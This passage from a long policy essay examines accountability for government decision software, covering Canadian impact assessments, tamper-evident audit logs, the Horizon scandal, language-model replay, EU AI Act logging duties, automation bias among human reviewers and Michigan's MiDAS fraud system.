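The assessment rated the system's effects on rights as little to none and its overall impact as moderate. The department reasoned that the software only sorts files and approves applications, so it cannot do much damage. A refused applicant can apply again, so the effect looks reversible on the form, but reapplying does not help if the applicant needed approval before a baby's birth and the baby has already been born.

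The study is weaker evidence about the triage system itself. The researchers collected about 3,200 posts on Canadian immigration, but only about 160 (5%) were in the groups on visitor visas. Nobody can tell from a post how the system sorted that person's file. Officers wrote the refusals, and long waits have many causes, so applicants might have been just as confused without the software. The researchers also did not test whether people who read the assessment understood their cases better.

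The comparison supports a narrower criticism. The documents explain how the department governs its model, but applicants want to know what evidence would be enough and how long they will wait. The department could answer part of this by publishing waiting times for each complexity tier and the main characteristics that put a file in the slower tiers. Outsiders could then also check whether applicants from some countries wait longer.

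### Are assessments just paperwork?

Critics say that agencies assess their own systems and rarely refuse a project. The first criticism is true of Canada, where each department answers the assessment questions about its own system, although the Secretariat oversees compliance and may ask for evidence.

Two published assessments from the department that runs Employment Insurance show what can go wrong. Officials may have to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim, and about 300,000 such tasks arise each year. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so it could close the cases where the model predicted no change.

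The first assessment, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covered a one-off exercise on old claims and scored 27 points, which was Level II at the time. The department's later assessment of a similar model scored 30 points but was only Level I, because the questionnaire had grown. Under the 2024 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the maximum was 126 points, so 30 was 24%. The later model therefore needed no expert review and no notice to claimants, though nothing in the two documents suggests that it was safer.

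Some of the answers are poor. The later assessment uses the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to explain separately why the effects will be brief, why they will hardly touch people's rights and why they will hardly touch their dignity. It also omits the first assessment's estimate that a claimant whom the model wrongly passed over would typically lose C$300, or C$900 on average.

Both assessments give the model's accuracy at identifying unchanged claims as 90%. The first also gives the probability of a change as around 10%. If that applies to all the claims, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would be right about 90% of the time without using a model. The accuracy figure might instead mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, which would be more useful, and an independent reviewer would have asked which was meant.

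It is harder to establish how often assessments stop a project. In Canada, even a system scored at Level IV, the highest level, can run with the Treasury Board's approval. But departments don't have to publish an assessment until a system is about to go live, so a team can abandon a project at the design stage without leaving a public record. The published assessments would look like a series of approvals even if the questionnaire had stopped half of all proposals. Governments sometimes abandon a system, as Amsterdam did with a welfare-fraud model after a pilot. To find out how often this happens in Canada, the Secretariat would have to count design-stage assessments as well.

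Defenders of assessments reply that assessments create duties and a record. They do create duties for systems at Level II and above. The visa system's expert review exists because the directive required it, and outsiders could learn from it what kind of model the department was using and why. Even a bad assessment can leave a useful record. Anyone can compare the two Employment Insurance documents and see that a higher score led to fewer safeguards.

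In the later document, the department also admitted that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions, that no process existed to grant or revoke access to it, and that the department had consulted nobody outside government. A lawyer for a claimant whose case the model had closed could start from those answers, and without the assessment might not have known that the model existed.

I find this reply convincing for published assessments but much less so for private ones, which is a weakness of the American memorandum. Published answers can still be false, and self-scoring remains a problem. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the senior official responsible for a programme approve each assessment before publication. The current guidance requires departments to approve assessments when they update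 them, which should at least give a parliamentary committee someone to question. The Secretariat could also have a separate team rescore a random sample of systems without seeing the original answers, then publish the differences.

Even that team would need something to check the answers against. According to the later Employment Insurance assessment, an audit trail records every recommendation the system makes and the version of the system that made it. The department earned four points for those two answers. Whether anyone could use the trail to reconstruct a claimant's case depends on what it contains.

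## Keeping logs from which a decision can be reconstructed

An audit trail is good enough if an outsider, such as a judge, an auditor or the claimant's lawyer, could use it a year later to work out why a particular person got a particular result. By then the office may have retrained the model, and the official who handled the file may have left.

### What to record

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish between records produced by a system, which show what it did, and records about it, such as test results and staff manuals. An outsider needs both, because a log can show which version of a model scored a claim, but only the test results show how often that version was wrong.

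Suppose the invented benefits office flags a claimant in March, writes to her, and decides in April that it has overpaid her. Its log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and time | No. 61204, 7 April 2026, 10:52 |
| Input data and source | January earnings: £300 (claimant's online form, 2 February); £900 (employer's payroll return, 20 February) |
| Versions | Scoring model 4.2; benefit rules in force from 1 January 2026 |
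| Output and threshold | Score of 0.81 on 2 March; the office flags scores of 0.70 or more |
| What the official saw | The score, both earnings figures, and a note that the claimant had not replied to the letter of 3 March |
| What the official did | Official 117 opened the file at 10:31 and viewed the payroll return. No calls or messages. |
| Decision and reasons | Recover £300. The claimant did not report £600 of earnings. |
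| Material left out | One document, uploaded by the claimant on 20 March. The software filed it as general correspondence and did not display it. |
| Later correction | No. 63880, 12 May 2026. The document was a payslip showing that £600 of the £900 was travel expenses, which do not count as earnings. Decision reversed. |

The correction is a separate record that refers to the first one. If the office had overwritten the April entry, nobody could later find out that the office had made the mistake, or count how often it made similar ones.

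If a language model summarised the file or drafted the letter, the log entry also needs the exact model version, the instructions the model received, the text of every document it retrieved, and each tool it used and the result. The entry should include settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, as well as the model's full output and any changes the official made to it.

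Solozobov points out that many logs hold enough to rerun a decision but too little to judge it. A log also records the data as the system received them, so if the payroll return was wrong, the log entry will be wrong too. Solozobov divides the necessary evidence into six groups of fields and rates how many of them different kinds of system fill by design. Fixed rules fill five, a statistical model combined with rules fills three, a statistical model with human review fills one, and teams of AI agents fill none. These ratings are one author's judgements about types of system, not measurements of real ones. But the order is plausible, because somebody has to write down a fixed rule before a computer can apply it, while an agent's reasons for choosing a step may not exist in readable form.

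### What the system left out

Without the row on material left out, the April entry would look sound. It would show that the office wrote to the claimant, waited a month, saw no reply and acted on the payroll return. An auditor checking the entry against the rules would probably pass it.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) proposes a right to audit what software leaves out of a case, which Niu calls "negative provenance". The concern is that whoever selects the documents can settle a decision that somebody else signs. For welfare and fraud checks, Niu would have the software attach a list to each case showing which data it included, which it found but excluded or gave less weight, and which it cut short for lack of space. Each exclusion would carry a standard reason code. Reviewers could then look for patterns across cases, such as the software routinely dropping documents that claimants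 upload.

The list does not need to reproduce every excluded document. A date, a type and a reason code would have been enough to lead an auditor to the payslip. But the list can include only material that the software found and rejected. A payslip in a database that the software never searched would have been absent from it, so the office also needs to record which sources the software searched.

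Niu has not tried the idea in a working office. In the paper's statistical analysis, Niu finds that as ten rich democracies put more of their services online, they became less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure in a given year. Niu accepts that this could mean either that there were fewer failures or that fewer became public. Ten countries are also too few to support firm conclusions.

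### Making later changes visible

A log is weak evidence if the office can quietly rewrite it. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a piece of text. The common SHA-256 formula always gives 64 characters, and changing one digit of the text gives a completely different result. In a chain, the office computes each record's fingerprint from the record itself and the fingerprint before it:

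```
h(n) = H( record n, h(n-1) )
```

Here H is the formula and h(n) is the fingerprint of record n. Suppose someone edits record 2 in a log of three records. With invented fingerprints, shortened to four characters:

| Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a91f | a91f |
| 2 | 5c20 | 08bd |
| 3 | e774 | 3f16 |

The edit changes the fingerprint of record 2 and of every record after it. However, a dishonest administrator could recompute them all in seconds and leave a chain that looks consistent. The office therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside its control, for example to the national auditor every night. If the auditor holds e774 and the log now ends in 3f16, someone has changed the log. Fingerprints from earlier nights would show roughly where the change was made.

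An administrator can still alter today's records before tonight's fingerprint goes out. The chain also protects only what the software recorded, so it would not have helped with the FBI searches that nobody logged.

Data protection law may require the office to delete personal details eventually, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. The office can avoid this conflict by keeping the details in a separate store and putting only their fingerprint in the chain. It can then delete the details without breaking the chain. It should mix a long random number into each fingerprint and delete that number along with the details. Otherwise, someone could try likely earnings figures until one matched the fingerprint. Fingerprints like these are also used in zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that an office followed a rule without revealing the data.

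### Horizon

An intact record can still be false. From 1999, the UK Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster make it up, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought.

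English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was reliable. After that, a sub-postmaster who said the figures were wrong had to point to a fault, but Fujitsu held the detailed records that might reveal one. The Post Office could request those records but often prosecuted without doing so.

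In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu had logged this kind of access only since 2009, and until 2015 the logs recorded when staff logged on and off but not what they did. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, criticising the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose its problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

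A hash chain would have preserved the false shortfalls in Horizon's records. The sub-postmasters lacked access to the detailed records, and the courts did not expect the Post Office to prove that its system worked. A benefits office has a similar advantage, because it holds the log and the claimant usually has only a few payslips. When someone disputes a decision, the office should have to disclose the full log entry, known faults in the software and a record of everyone who could change the data. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to reform the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly.

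### Replaying decisions

An office can test its log by replaying decisions. It takes a random sample, feeds the recorded inputs into the recorded versions of the rules and model, and compares the results with those in the log. A mismatch suggests a missing input, an unrecorded change to the software or an altered record.

Suppose the office replays 300 of its 100,000 scores and all of them match. If the true mismatch rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no mismatches would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. When every replay matches, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 replays. One mismatch in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

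A rate just under 1% could still mean that nearly 1,000 people are affected. Random samples also miss small groups. If a fault affected only 200 claimants, a sample of 300 would miss all of them more than half the time, so the office should sample unusual types of claim separately.

A wrong decision can also replay perfectly, as Robodebt's averaging would have. For some of the sample, the auditors should therefore trace the inputs back to the employer or bank that supplied them. They should also ask someone from outside the office to read a few dozen complete entries and write down why each claimant got their result. This tests the parts of a decision that no computer can rerun, such as the official's reasons.

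### Why language models may not replay

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most likely word, but the outputs often still differ. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran the same prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different outputs.

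*The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out the company's explanation. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. A claimant's letter could therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was. Suppliers may also replace a model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes.

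Exact replay is possible, but it can slow the system down. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that made a small model give identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Another project enforces exact repetition only for the requests that need it, which would suit an office that uses a model for both benefit decisions and meeting notes. An office could also run a model on its own machine, one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model run this way replayed exactly when it started from the same random seed.

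Otherwise, that paper's approach is to store everything that could vary, including the model's output, and then measure how often a rerun leads to the same action. The stored output shows what the official read, which matters more than whether the model would write it again. The match rate is also informative. If an agent asks for a payslip in 19 of 20 reruns and closes the file in the other, a claimant whose file it closed has a good reason to ask for a fresh decision.

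Establishing which of an agent's steps caused a result is harder still. Mahale examined this with an invented four-step agent in which one retrieval largely determined the outcome and two other steps had no effect on it. Mahale changed one step, reran the later ones and checked whether the outcome changed. When the later steps made fresh random choices, one of the irrelevant steps scored exactly the same as the decisive retrieval. When they reused the original random numbers, the irrelevant steps correctly scored zero, but so did the decisive retrieval on about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out.

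Real agents may behave differently from this small example. Still, an office that wants to trace causes this way will need to log the random numbers, and a supplier may not provide them. Two reasonable rules for identifying the responsible step also disagreed in 52 of 60 runs. One rule selected the step at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other selected the step whose own choice made the difference. An office that tells a claimant what "caused" an agent's decision should state which rule it used.

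### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less than the entry above. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum fields for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, but not for other high-risk systems, such as those that assess benefit claims. The biometric systems must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

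A benefits office could therefore comply with a log that does not show what the official saw. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the letter of the recording duty and still fail to support human oversight, which the Act requires separately. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and calls ordinary technical logs insufficient for compliance where people and AI work together. It proposes also logging the points at which a person checked the work, each handover of authority, and who was responsible for the final decision. These are sensible additions, but Article 12 mentions none of them for most systems, so it is a generous reading to say that it requires them. Technical standards could settle the question. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk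 systems had been published, on quality management.

Article 19 covers the system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and Article 26 covers the deployer, here the benefits office. The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the office may have little to keep, so its contract should guarantee access to them.

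The Act's logging duties, like its other high-risk duties, start in December 2027 for benefits systems. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities' older systems. Mahale points out that people have had a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions since August 2026, 16 months before the start of the duty to keep logs that could support one.

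### How long to keep a log

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many benefit disputes. HMRC wrote to Simon Pilbrow two years after his flight home, and under Robodebt people could need payslips from five years earlier. An office should keep the full log entry until the appeal deadline has passed and auditors have examined that year's decisions. It should also suspend deletion whenever a claimant complains.

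The invented office does not need to keep every record in that much detail. Solozobov describes full, sampled and lightweight records. The office could keep full entries for the 5,000 people it flags, and only the score and the software versions for most of the other 95,000. It would also need full entries for a random sample of those 95,000, because half of the seriously overpaid claimants are among them.

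European data protection law, by contrast, requires organisations to collect only the data they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when that purpose ends. One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues believed that the GDPR and other rules require "endless retention" of business records, though the GDPR requires nearly the opposite.

### Logs as surveillance

A log of what an official opened, for how long and with what result also records that official's working day. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 47 said their organisations used such records to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 31 mentioned legal or regulatory compliance as a purpose.

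The researchers call the wider effect "accountability capture", borrowing from Philip Agre, who in 1993 used "capture" for the reorganisation of work so that computers can track it. Fifty-eight respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. Some described colleagues becoming more careful. But 23 reported that staff had resisted or evaded the records, and one had seen people make mass changes to data to meet their targets, then undo the changes after the audit. A chained log of every edit would have exposed this, but it would also have given staff another reason to feel watched.

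The survey respondents had software experience, were recruited through an online platform, and described their own workplaces. Their answers show that these effects occur, but say little about how common they are in a benefits office.

Claimants also have reason to worry, because a detailed log puts their earnings, letters and family circumstances in one more place. An office that builds a log to explain decisions could later use it to train a fraud model. Only 18 of the respondents saw reuse of the data as a concern for their organisation's record-keeping.

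Abandoning the log would protect neither group. Without the April entry, the claimant could not show that the office had her payslip, and Official 117 could not show that the software had hidden it. Restricting what the log contains and who may use it would be better. The office can record the documents an official saw and the decision they made without recording keystrokes or breaks. It can ban the use of the log for performance targets and for training models, allow searches of named staff only in a documented investigation, and log those searches. Claimants should be able to read their own entries, and staff representatives should have a say in the design.

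But privacy measures can go too far. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not match. This protected passers-by but made it harder to check whether the system treated different groups fairly. An office that plans to delete part of its log should first ask its auditors which checks they could no longer do.

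## Making human review real

The April entry in that log shows that an official opened the file, read the payroll return and took 21 minutes to decide. The decision was still wrong, because the software had not displayed the claimant's payslip. Many laws that let governments use software depend on officials to catch such mistakes.

Legislators like the consistency of software but worry about cases that do not fit its rules. They expect a human reviewer to correct errors, consider circumstances that the software ignores, and take responsibility for the result. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers that rely on human reviewers. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress officials' freedom to depart from the software's advice, and seven require "meaningful" human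 involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police using live face recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

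The usual remedies for over-reliance are explanations and training, but explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and over-reliance persists after training. Green traces the problem to the task itself. Agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

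Ineffective human review may still make a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that such a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which raises the concerns that had troubled the court.

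Human review can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false face recognition match, the chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detectives had not chosen the system, which the chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A judge who detains someone against a score's advice may know something the score leaves out, so overrides can't all be counted as errors. Green also cites an exception, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's mistakes. The study notes earlier findings that time pressure may increase over-reliance and that having to answer to other people reduces it, and an agency controls both conditions.

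Reviewers also have a much better chance of correcting a mistaken benefits flag than a mistaken prediction about crime, because they can look up the answer. An official can find out whether the office overpaid someone in January, but nobody can check today whether a defendant will be arrested next year.

### Experiments on following advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for both by giving people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

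In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but it also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither greater deference to the algorithm nor this bias against minority teachers. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The experiments give little reason to think that officials defer to software more than to a human expert, though officials who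 defer to both equally would still miss the software's errors.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Such caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers had fixed in advance how many suggestions were right.

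| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but wrong suggestions made their answers less accurate. On 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly 38% of the time without a suggestion, 73% with a right one and about 19% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, although only four of the 35 questions were easy.

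Caseworkers also ignored good advice. Those given nearly perfect suggestions by the chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so their own judgement made the final answers worse than the chatbot's. Caseworkers reported following the suggestions about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

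Since the caseworkers could not consult the rules, the experiment measures how well people spot errors from memory. An official with the file open and time to read it should do better, though one with only two minutes per case may not.

Niu suggests that human review will run into more problems as offices adopt language models, because approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the evidence behind it. An official who disagrees also risks a reputation for being obstructive. Niu does not measure how often officials give in to these pressures, but an office can check whether its own officials do.

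### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out criteria for human review in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. They must consider the relevant data and act before the decision takes effect. The criteria apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

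The ICO has also looked at how employers use software to score job applicants. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought the scores only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the software was in practice making them. In the ICO's example, a manager reads the answers of candidates whom the tool rates green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject them. HMRC's staff were in a similar position when they suspended Child Benefit by hand with little information beyond a flag.

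How an agency classifies a decision affects people's rights, because the UK's special safeguards cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement. EPIC objected to the narrow scope of the ICO's guidance, warning of a loophole in which a person presses a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions. Under the ICO's criteria, merely pressing a button should not count as meaningful involvement. But the agency making the decision initially classifies its own process, and a claimant cannot see whether the official read the file. The agency could avoid the dispute by offering the same safeguards to everyone it flags.

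### The duty to inquire

Where those safeguards do not apply, a claimant in England may be able to rely on the authority's *Tameside* duty to gather the information it needs to answer the right legal question. The *Tameside* case began when a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the new school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan for non-selective schools.

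The order was unlawful. As Huq explains, the minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

An official in the invented benefits office should determine whether the office overpaid this claimant, which a score of 0.81 does not establish. Reasonable steps would include checking the payroll return and any reply from the claimant. The office also knows that four in five of its flags are wrong, so it would struggle to justify treating a flag as sufficient evidence.

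Courts apply the duty lightly. In a 2014 case, the High Court held that an authority breaches it only if the missing information was so important that deciding without it was irrational. If the office's flags were right 95% of the time and each check took several days, a court might well accept that the office could rely on the flags. In 2019 the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has the relevant information. That would help a claimant whose payments an official "may" suspend, because the official would need to know about the hardship a suspension would cause as well as the suspected overpayment.

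### Testing for rubber-stamping

Before a case reaches court, an office can check whether its reviewers are contributing anything to its decisions. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), published on the legal blog Data Protection Report, describes the ICO's early position that organisations should look for reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

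The rate of agreement is the easiest thing to measure. Only 1,000 of the invented office's 5,000 flags are right, so careful reviewers should reject about 80% of them. If they accept 95%, at least 3,750 of the flags they accept are wrong. But a low acceptance rate does not prove that anyone has read the files, as three imaginary teams of reviewers show:

| | Flags accepted | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Overpaid claimants missed |
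|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every file and makes no mistakes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 95% without reading | 4,750 | 950 | 3,800 | 50 |
| Accepts 20% without reading | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 800 |

The first and third teams have the same acceptance rate. A manager who set an 80% rejection target could make the second team perform like the third. The office also needs to estimate independently how many flags are right by fully investigating a random sample, because an estimate based on the reviewers' own decisions would repeat their mistakes.

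The time spent on each case is another way to check whether human review is real. Reviewing 5,000 flags at 20 minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a working year for one official. At two minutes each, it takes about 167 hours. If the office has allotted only 167 hours, even conscientious staff cannot compare earnings records and read claimants' letters. Longer times don't guarantee a real review, since someone can leave a file open without reading it.

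The office can test whether reviewers notice errors by planting some. It takes closed cases in which an investigation found no overpayment, changes the identifying details and puts them in the queue as flagged. The payment software must block any decision on these files from reaching a real person. If the office plants 60 wrong flags over a year and reviewers reject 45, their success rate is 75%, though with a sample of this size the true rate is probably between 64% and 86%. The office should plant some correct flags too, or a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. It could also include pairs of files that differ only in a name suggesting the claimant's ethnic background, to test for selective adherence.

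In a blind second review, another official decides a random sample of 200 real cases without seeing the score or the first decision, which takes about 67 hours. The simple rate of agreement is misleading because two officials who each accept 95% of flags without reading them would agree on about 90% of cases by chance (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). A more useful measure is the share of flags accepted by the first official that the second would also accept. If the first was rubber-stamping and the second was careful, that share would be about 20%.

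These tests might not have caught the missing payslip, because a second official using the same screen would not have seen it either. At least some second reviewers should therefore search the original records.

If reviewers fail, the office can change how they work. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm better when they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The office could therefore hide the score until the official has compared the earnings records. It could also mix unflagged files into the queue, so that a file's presence there no longer suggests a problem. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, which makes it easier to agree with the algorithm than to disagree. An office that requires reasons for rejecting a flag should also require them for accepting one.

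### When to keep the reviewer

Green would put the main check before an agency starts using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would publish its justification, including evidence that the planned human review works, and wait for public review and approval. Green thinks an agency that does not trust an algorithm without a human reviewer should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

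Applied strictly, this might rule out the invented office's model, whose flags are wrong four times in five. That seems too strict for a tool that only selects files for checking. To find 1,000 overpaid claimants by opening files at random, officials would have to check about 50,000 files, taking some 16,700 hours instead of the 1,670 needed with the model. The model is worth having as long as payments continue during the check and the check is real. Cutting each review to two minutes would save 1,500 hours, but if officials then accepted 95% of the flags, the office would wrongly pursue 3,800 households.

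An office that does not have 1,670 hours for review should therefore review fewer flags. With 667 hours, it could spend 20 minutes on each of the 2,000 highest scores and take no action on the other 3,000. This would be safer than spending eight minutes on each of the 5,000. The office would miss some overpayments, but it would be aware of doing so.

Green's approach is most persuasive where officials cannot check the tool's answer, as when it predicts whether a child will come to harm. Before buying the tool, the agency should test officials with and without it on past cases whose outcomes it knows. If the tool does not improve their decisions, requiring a human to make the final decision does not justify buying it.

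Some decisions need no reviewer because the law fixes the outcome, as when a payment ends on a child's birthday. An official who approves each of these cases has nothing to decide. The office would do better to automate such decisions openly, where the law allows it, and let anyone who thinks the outcome is wrong reach a person who can correct it.

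## Giving notice, reasons, appeal and compensation

To reach that person, a claimant has to know that the office has made a decision about her, what the decision is based on and how to object. If the office is already taking her money, she also needs it to stop during the review. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency failed at almost all of these steps, and it wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud through its software.

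### How MiDAS found fraud

The agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five claimants, the software looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If no answer arrived, MiDAS recorded that the person had knowingly lied to obtain benefits.

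Some multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant also stated that any error was unintentional. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. The software followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written and a contractor had coded. Staff who decided cases by hand used the same trees. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But Mendyk's file showed the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, beside changes completed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

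Many of the discrepancies were not real either. Employers often reported wages quarterly, and the agency spread the total evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended averaging when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It had also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, and that the questionnaire make clear that people had to answer it. The agency adopted the averaging but neither safeguard.

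### Notices and penalties

MiDAS often examined claims that had ended months or years earlier. It posted questionnaires and findings to online accounts that people had stopped checking, or mailed them to old addresses. Mendyk's went to a house she had left. Each person found to have committed fraud was supposed to get two notices with the same title and form number. In one, the agency explained why it thought it had overpaid them, and in the other it accused them of misleading it, without explaining why it thought the error was deliberate. They had 30 days to appeal, and the agency didn't tell them in either notice that it could accept a late appeal for good cause.

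The penalty was up to four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $7,095 for the benefits and $28,380 for the penalty. A state official told the Associated Press (2017) that these were the highest penalties for unemployment fraud in the country. If people did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency took Grant Bauserman's money even though he had received notice and replied on time. It demanded $19,910 in December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Bauserman protested online, and the agency forwarded the protest to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. In June 2015, with the protest still undecided, the agency seized his tax refund. On 30 September, three weeks after he sued, it accepted that he had been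 eligible all along, and it later returned the money.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found in 2021 that when people called the collections department with a question about an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The head of the collections department had no power to stop a collection. Appeals were slow, and FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

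### What the review found

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and reviewed the old ones after federal officials and a separate lawsuit challenged the practice. The error rate usually quoted, 93%, comes from the first group of cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong.

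*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the final review, which covered far more cases. Nobody had appealed in any of them.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid the person, who had not intended fraud. The 85% is therefore the error rate for accusations of fraud, and the error rate for findings of overpayment must have been lower. Claimants owed much more when the agency found fraud. Cahoo would have owed $7,095 for an honest mistake, but owed five times that for fraud.

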